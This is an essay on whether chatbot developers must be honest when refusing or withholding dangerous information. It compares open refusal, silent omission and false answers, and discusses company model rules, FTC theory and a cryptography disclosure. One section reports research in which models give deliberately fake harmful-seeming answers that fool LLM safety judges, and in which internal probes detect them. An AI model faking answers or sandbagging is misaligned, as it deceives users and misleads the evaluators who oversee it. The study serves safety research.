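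A swimming pool manager asks a chatbot which of her cleaning products would give off a poisonous gas if mixed, and how someone would make a lot of it. She wants to prevent an accident. A person planning an attack could type the same words, and the chatbot cannot reliably tell the two apart.

In an *open refusal*, the chatbot says it won't explain how to make the gas. The manager has learned nothing false and can ask her supplier. Negligence law rarely requires strangers to help each other, so the refusal would probably be lawful even if the chatbot gave no safety advice, unless the company had encouraged her to rely on it for such advice.

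In an *openly partial answer*, the chatbot tells her which products to store separately and what to do if she smells gas, then adds that it has left out how to produce the gas. This gives her what she needs without deceiving her. The developer still has to take care that the advice is safe to follow on its own.

*Silent withholding* could look almost the same. The chatbot lists combinations to avoid but omits the most dangerous one, and presents the list as complete. Every sentence is true, but the answer is a half-truth, like that of the house seller who mentioned the roof repair but not the later leak. Omitting the combination is also careless, since the manager may put two drums side by side because they weren't on the list.

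In a *deliberately false answer*, the chatbot describes a method that sounds expert but would not work, or tells her that a dangerous combination of products is harmless. A developer that designed it to do this would plainly breach the duty not to deceive. The false answer might also cause the accident she was trying to prevent.

| Response | Duty not to deceive | Duty to take care | Duty of candour, if one applied |
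|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Met | Usually met | Met only about the refusal itself |
| Partial answer that says so | Met | Met if the advice is safe on its own | Largely met |
| Silent withholding | Usually breached | Breached if the gap foreseeably causes injury | Breached |
| Deliberately false answer | Breached | Breached if an innocent user could foreseeably be hurt | Breached |

A chatbot's developer does not usually owe its users a duty of candour. A doctor does owe patients that duty, but the therapeutic exception allows her to withhold information to protect the patient's own health. A chatbot's refusal to give information about a dangerous gas, by contrast, mainly protects other people.

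A refusal can also contain a lie. If the chatbot says it has no information about the gas when its developer trained it to withhold that information, the manager may conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Similarly, a judge can examine a government's claim of state secrecy, because the government admits that it has something to disclose, but has nothing to examine if the government falsely denies having any records.

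### Lying to people who mean harm

There is a serious argument for giving attackers false answers. An attacker who is openly refused knows he has failed, so he can reword the question and try again. A convincing false answer might lead him to stop asking and waste time on a method that doesn't work. He would also have little hope of winning a lawsuit over the deception, because English courts since *Holman v Johnson* (1775) have generally refused to help a claimant whose case rests on his own illegal act.

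Giving attackers fake answers would also mislead innocent people. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the gas and ten of them mean harm. The developer uses software that flags nine of those ten, but also flags 1% of everyone else. The developer would then lie to nine attackers and about 100 innocent people, or about 11 for each attacker. If it refused openly, those 100 people would not get an answer, but they would not be misled.

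Undercover police officers lie to suspects, but they normally have a reason to suspect a particular person, and a court may later examine what they did. A chatbot that lied to prevent harm would be doing so based on one question. Its true warnings could also become less useful. A pool manager who knows that chatbots sometimes give false information about chemistry has less reason to believe one that tells her to keep two drums of chemicals apart.

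A prominent notice that the chatbot may give false answers to dangerous questions would make the practice less deceptive. It would also remove much of the benefit, since attackers could read it too. The developer could still be liable if someone got hurt.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Honesty and transparency are among the five values on which the document is now based. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains them as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

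The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier addressed quiet refusals directly. It instructed models either to help as well as they could or to be open about where they fell short. It ruled out "sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best available. A model could withhold its reason for refusing if explaining it would be risky. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

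Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays the same role for the Claude models. Claude should say when it is declining all or part of a task, though it doesn't have to explain why, and it should not pass off a watered-down result as its best work. The rules also cover false impressions created with technically true statements, which would include the pool manager's incomplete list. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, but on refusals the two approaches lead to much the same behaviour.

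Both companies let deployers keep their instructions confidential, within limits. Suppose the pool manager's supplier runs the chatbot on its website and has told it not to reveal the formula of a cleaning product. Under Anthropic's rules, the chatbot can keep the formula secret, but whatever the supplier has instructed, it should tell her what it can't help with, so that she can ask elsewhere, and give basic safety information if a life is at risk. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, models were not to reveal the exact wording of a deployer's instructions without permission, but they were not to make up false instructions either.

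These rules allow the first two responses to the pool manager and prohibit the other two. But the companies wrote the rules for themselves, and a user cannot sue merely because a model broke one. Neither company promises full compliance. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

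A claimant injured after an AI system silently omitted information could still cite the rules in court as evidence that the industry considers open refusal both possible and proper.

### Models that fake a dangerous answer

Models sometimes give false answers to dangerous requests even though their developers have not asked them to. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) found that some leading models produce text that sounds harmful but is useless because of subtle errors.

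In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, researchers gave each model a harmful request and told it that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once. It could refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a fake answer. The model wrote out its reasoning, then chose one of the three and responded. According to a detailed summary of the paper, the researchers tested more than 80 models, and many of the leading ones preferred to give a fake answer.

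Models from the same company behaved very differently. Grok 3 rarely faked an answer, while Grok 4 and Grok 3 mini often did. The researchers checked whether the method of later training, the ability to reason step by step or a general tendency to lie explained the differences, and none did. More capable models were not clearly more likely to fake an answer, but the answers they faked were more convincing.

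This experiment shows that a developer cannot assume that training a model to avoid harm will make it refuse openly. It doesn't show how often an ordinary user gets a fake, because the instructions described faking as an option and gave examples of it, and a pool manager would never give a model such instructions.

#### Fooling the testers

Fake answers also mislead people who test models for safety. Testers try to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and often use a second AI system to judge whether they have succeeded. Panfilov and colleagues instructed models to write fake answers and ran them through eight of these judges. The answers could fool all eight, because they looked dangerous and the judges could not check whether the methods they described would work.

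A tester who relies on these judges may therefore record a dangerous leak when the model has leaked nothing. This error makes a model look less safe than it is and could also hide real differences between models. A developer that cites such scores in a public statement about catastrophic risk might have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable, as California's SB 53 requires.

Examining the model's internal activity worked better. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on this activity while the model responded under instructions to be honest or dishonest. On three models with public weights, the probe flagged more than 99% of the fakes and fewer than 5% of ordinary answers.

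To check that the probe was detecting dishonesty and not just a dangerous subject, the researchers added harmful themes to maths problems whose correct answers they knew. Without any intervention, one model gave deliberately wrong answers about 52% of the time. Shifting its internal activity in the direction the probe had identified raised the figure to 96%, and shifting it the opposite way lowered it to 5%. This suggests that the probe had found something that helps produce the false answers.

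A developer that had never heard of such fakes could hardly have intended to deceive anyone with them. That excuse is weaker now that a method for finding them has been published, and when a model's weights are secret, usually only the developer can use that method. If the developer's own tests showed frequent fakes and it kept telling customers that its model refuses openly, a court could find that statement reckless, which is enough for fraud under *Derry v Peek*.

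The study also offers some evidence that lying to attackers can work as a defense. The researchers told a model to give fake answers to harmful requests, then attacked it with a program that adjusts a prompt until a judge reports success. The judge counted the final prompts as successful, but the probe classified 96% of the resulting answers as fakes. The researchers warned that developers who rely on this defense could feel safer than they are, and that the dishonesty might spread to other subjects.

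### Safety limits under the FTC's proposal

The FTC developed its theory of hidden steering with ideology in mind. But motive is irrelevant under the theory, so a developer could not avoid liability just by showing that it acted for safety reasons.

The first issue would be what users expect. Most people probably expect a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a poisonous gas, particularly if its developer advertises safety, as Anthropic does. A customer who chose Grok because xAI advertised "unfiltered answers" might expect fewer limits. Hardly anyone expects a chatbot to give a false method or a list with a dangerous gap.

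An open refusal would rarely be deceptive under this theory, because it gives notice when the user needs it. Silently withholding information looks much more like one of the FTC's examples, a system that avoids politically sensitive topics without telling users. The omission would also be material to the pool manager, who would have phoned her supplier if she had known the list was incomplete.

The theory fits poorly when a model fakes an answer because of some unexplained effect of its training, since the model is neither hallucinating in the FTC's sense nor following a company's decision to steer it. The case for calling it steering would be stronger if the developer discovered the behavior and kept it because it frustrated attackers.

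The FTC would probably not consider the Model Spec prominent enough to serve as notice of OpenAI's safety limits, because few users read it. If a developer publishes a rule that its models are open about refusing, but secretly trains them to give worse answers on some subject, the FTC could treat the rule as a false claim about the product, much as it treated DoNotPay's advertising. The 2025 Model Spec also promised further transparency if OpenAI significantly adapted its models' behaviour, and Mowshowitz reports that the principles containing that promise have not changed.

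Developers may object that disclosure would help attackers get around the limits. That is a good reason not to publish the exact words that trigger a refusal, but the pool manager needs to know only that the chatbot has left something out. SB 53 takes a similar approach in its rules on redacted safety documents.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Companies also have to decide how open to be about withholding dangerous knowledge of their own. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the US government's newer standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

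The companies said they had told the US government promptly and had consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also did not name the affected algorithms. They did not list those names among the things withheld, but the phrase "some of the cryptography" makes it clear to any careful reader that the description is partial.

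Anthropic has published more detail when the risk was lower. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and another on a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the details gave criminals nothing to exploit.

The December statement risks deceiving people mainly by reassuring them that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". If the companies knew that criminals could exploit the weaknesses within weeks, that reassurance would be false, and their openness about withholding the methods would not excuse it. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether it is true. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies, including the National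 Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA's own notice that day described the discoveries as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". A threat can be significant without being immediate, but someone responsible for a hospital's network might respond to the two notices very differently.

The companies acted on their warning by moving up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They also urged everyone else to hurry. Both steps make the reassurance less likely to persuade others to delay.

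#### The case for fuller disclosure

Anyone who has to replace old cryptography needs to know which algorithms are weak. A bank may use several algorithms in thousands of places, and without this information it could spend months on systems that were never at risk. Bitcoin owners have a similar problem. The Rupture Brief notes that bitcoin's signatures depend on a type of mathematics called elliptic curves, and that the companies did not reveal whether this is affected. Bitcoin's price rose about 3% and had fallen back by mid-afternoon, as investors tried to interpret a statement that never mentioned bitcoin.

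Publication would also let other researchers check the findings. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post on the July attacks, explains that checking is very easy for a complete attack like the one on HAWK, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Checking a small improvement on known attacks is harder. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

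Secrets can also leak. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for years until someone stole the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 attackers used the flaw to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and disrupted hospitals across England. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has an interest in some weaknesses staying secret.

The case for withholding is stronger here than it was for Windows. Microsoft released an update that fixed its flaw two months before WannaCry, though many users had not installed it. Nobody can patch a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics, so people have to replace the algorithm wherever they use it, which can take years. Naming the algorithm now would tell attackers where to look before most users could replace it.

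That argument weakens with time. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes the companies' warning that "American labs are not the only research labs". If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, secrecy protects people only until that happens. The companies could commit to a date for naming the algorithms, as security researchers commonly do when they give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw. They could also let independent cryptographers examine the evidence in confidence and publish a judgment on how urgent the threat is.

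#### What the chatbots should answer

The announcement creates a problem for the companies' products. Suppose a network engineer asks Claude or ChatGPT whether one of the weak algorithms is secure. A model trained before the discovery might reply that nobody has found a serious weakness in it. That answer would reflect the model's training text, but the company would know it was false. If the company noticed such answers and didn't correct them, it would be hard to call them innocent mistakes.

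If the chatbot openly refused to answer only when asked about the weak algorithms, its refusals would reveal which ones they were. It would have to give the same answer about every older algorithm that might be affected. For example, it could say that the companies have announced weaknesses without saying where they are, and that the engineer should plan to switch. American intelligence agencies use a similar method when they decline to confirm or deny that a record exists. The engineer would not get the fact she asked for, but the answer would not give her false confidence in her system.

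### The five questions

1. **Who owes the truth?** The developer answers for limits it builds into a model, and the deployer for those it adds through its instructions.
2. **To whom?** The duty not to deceive protects the user who asks. An attacker would struggle to enforce it. People who depend on a weak algorithm generally have no claim to be told which one it is.
3. **About what?** The user should learn that the company has held something back, but not necessarily what it is or why.
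4. **What counts as a breach?** An answer that the company knows to be false, or that it has made incomplete while presenting it as complete, can breach the duty not to deceive. An open refusal does not.
5. **What is the remedy?** An injured user could claim damages, and under its proposal the FTC could order a company to stop hidden steering or disclose it. The developers' own rules on honesty provide no remedy.
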